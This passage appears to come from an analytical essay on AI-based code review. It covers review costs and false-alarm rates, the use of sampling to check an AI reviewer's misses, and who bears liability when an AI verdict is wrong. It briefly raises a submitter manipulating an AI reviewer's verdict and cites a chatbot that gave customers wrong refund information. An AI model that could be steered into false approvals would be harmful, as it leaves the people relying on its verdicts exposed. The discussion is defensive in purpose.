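Broader figures come from Faros AI, which analyses engineering data. Philipp Dubach cites its June 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and review time rose 91%. Hyrax (2026) cites a later Faros report on 22,000 developers, in which median time in review rose 441.5% and merges with no review rose 31.3%. The 31.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many merges went unreviewed before. If it measures the number of unreviewed merges, and total merges grew about as fast as completed tasks (34%), the share of merges that went unreviewed barely changed.

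People who do review a change can also be deceived. Lamb and colleagues write that even organisations with two-person review could easily miss an attack like the one in 2025 on tj-actions, a widely used build tool, where the attacker disguised both the code and its apparent author. SLSA does not address reviewers who are tricked into approving bad code or who approve without looking, according to version 1.1 of its threat list. A rule that requires two human approvals therefore cannot guarantee that either reviewer examined the change carefully.

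AI review is also cheaper than human review. Cloudflare's reviews cost $1.19 each on average, which comes to a little over $3 per merge request. That would pay for about two minutes of work by an engineer earning $100 an hour. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. If a person spent 15 extra minutes on each, the company would need more than 60 people reviewing full-time. If only 5% needed the extra time, about three people would be enough.

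A human backstop is therefore most useful when it is selective. Datadog says its system guides reviewers to the areas where their judgement matters most. This requires few false alarms, and the company reports cutting the rate from over 10% to below 0.03%. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that would reduce false alarms from about 1,000 to three. The lower rate may come from the months in which the system ran on live code. It can't come from the test set that Lamb and colleagues describe, because that set contained only "hundreds" of changes and a single false alarm would put the rate above 0.1%.

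If people look only at what the AI flags, a false benign verdict also means no person checks the change. An operator can reduce this risk by sending people a random sample of approved changes, plus every change to sensitive parts such as login code, whatever the verdict. The operator can also use the sample to estimate the AI's miss rate. Reviewers should ideally form a view before they see the AI's, since seeing "approved" first encourages them to agree.

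### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Suppose a company installs a package because a marketplace's AI reviewer classified it as harmless, and the package steals the company's customer data. The attacker is to blame but may be impossible to find. The company may then hold the marketplace responsible, and the marketplace may blame the model's supplier, while the customers hold the company responsible.

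In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. Britain's House of Lords held that someone who gives such a reference can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". An operator that publishes AI verdicts under a similar disclaimer would hope for the same protection, though courts elsewhere may treat disclaimers differently.

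In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered whether an airline was responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about refunds. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The customer had dealt directly with the airline, whereas someone who sees a badge on a publisher's website may have no relationship with the reviewer. Neither case involved a submitter who had manipulated the verdict.

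Technical records can help settle such a dispute, but they don't determine who pays. A signed verdict shows who issued it, for which files and when, so it is harder for an operator to deny the verdict or for a publisher to exaggerate it. SLSA's verification summaries let a user "simply trust that party's decision", but the format contains no promise of compensation. A relying party that wants such a promise must negotiate a contract stating which verdicts it may rely on, for what purpose and up to what loss.

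There is a good argument for making operators pay for their reviewers' misses, since they can measure the miss rates and are best placed to reduce them. But an operator that charges a few pence for a review, or nothing, can't insure every user against every miss. If it had to, it would probably stop publishing verdicts or reject anything unusual. A more workable rule would hold operators responsible for what they control, such as whether they examined what they said they had, reported unread files and withdrew verdicts they knew to be wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against TRUSTe took this approach. It concerned skipped yearly checks and did not require proof that any particular website had harmed a visitor.
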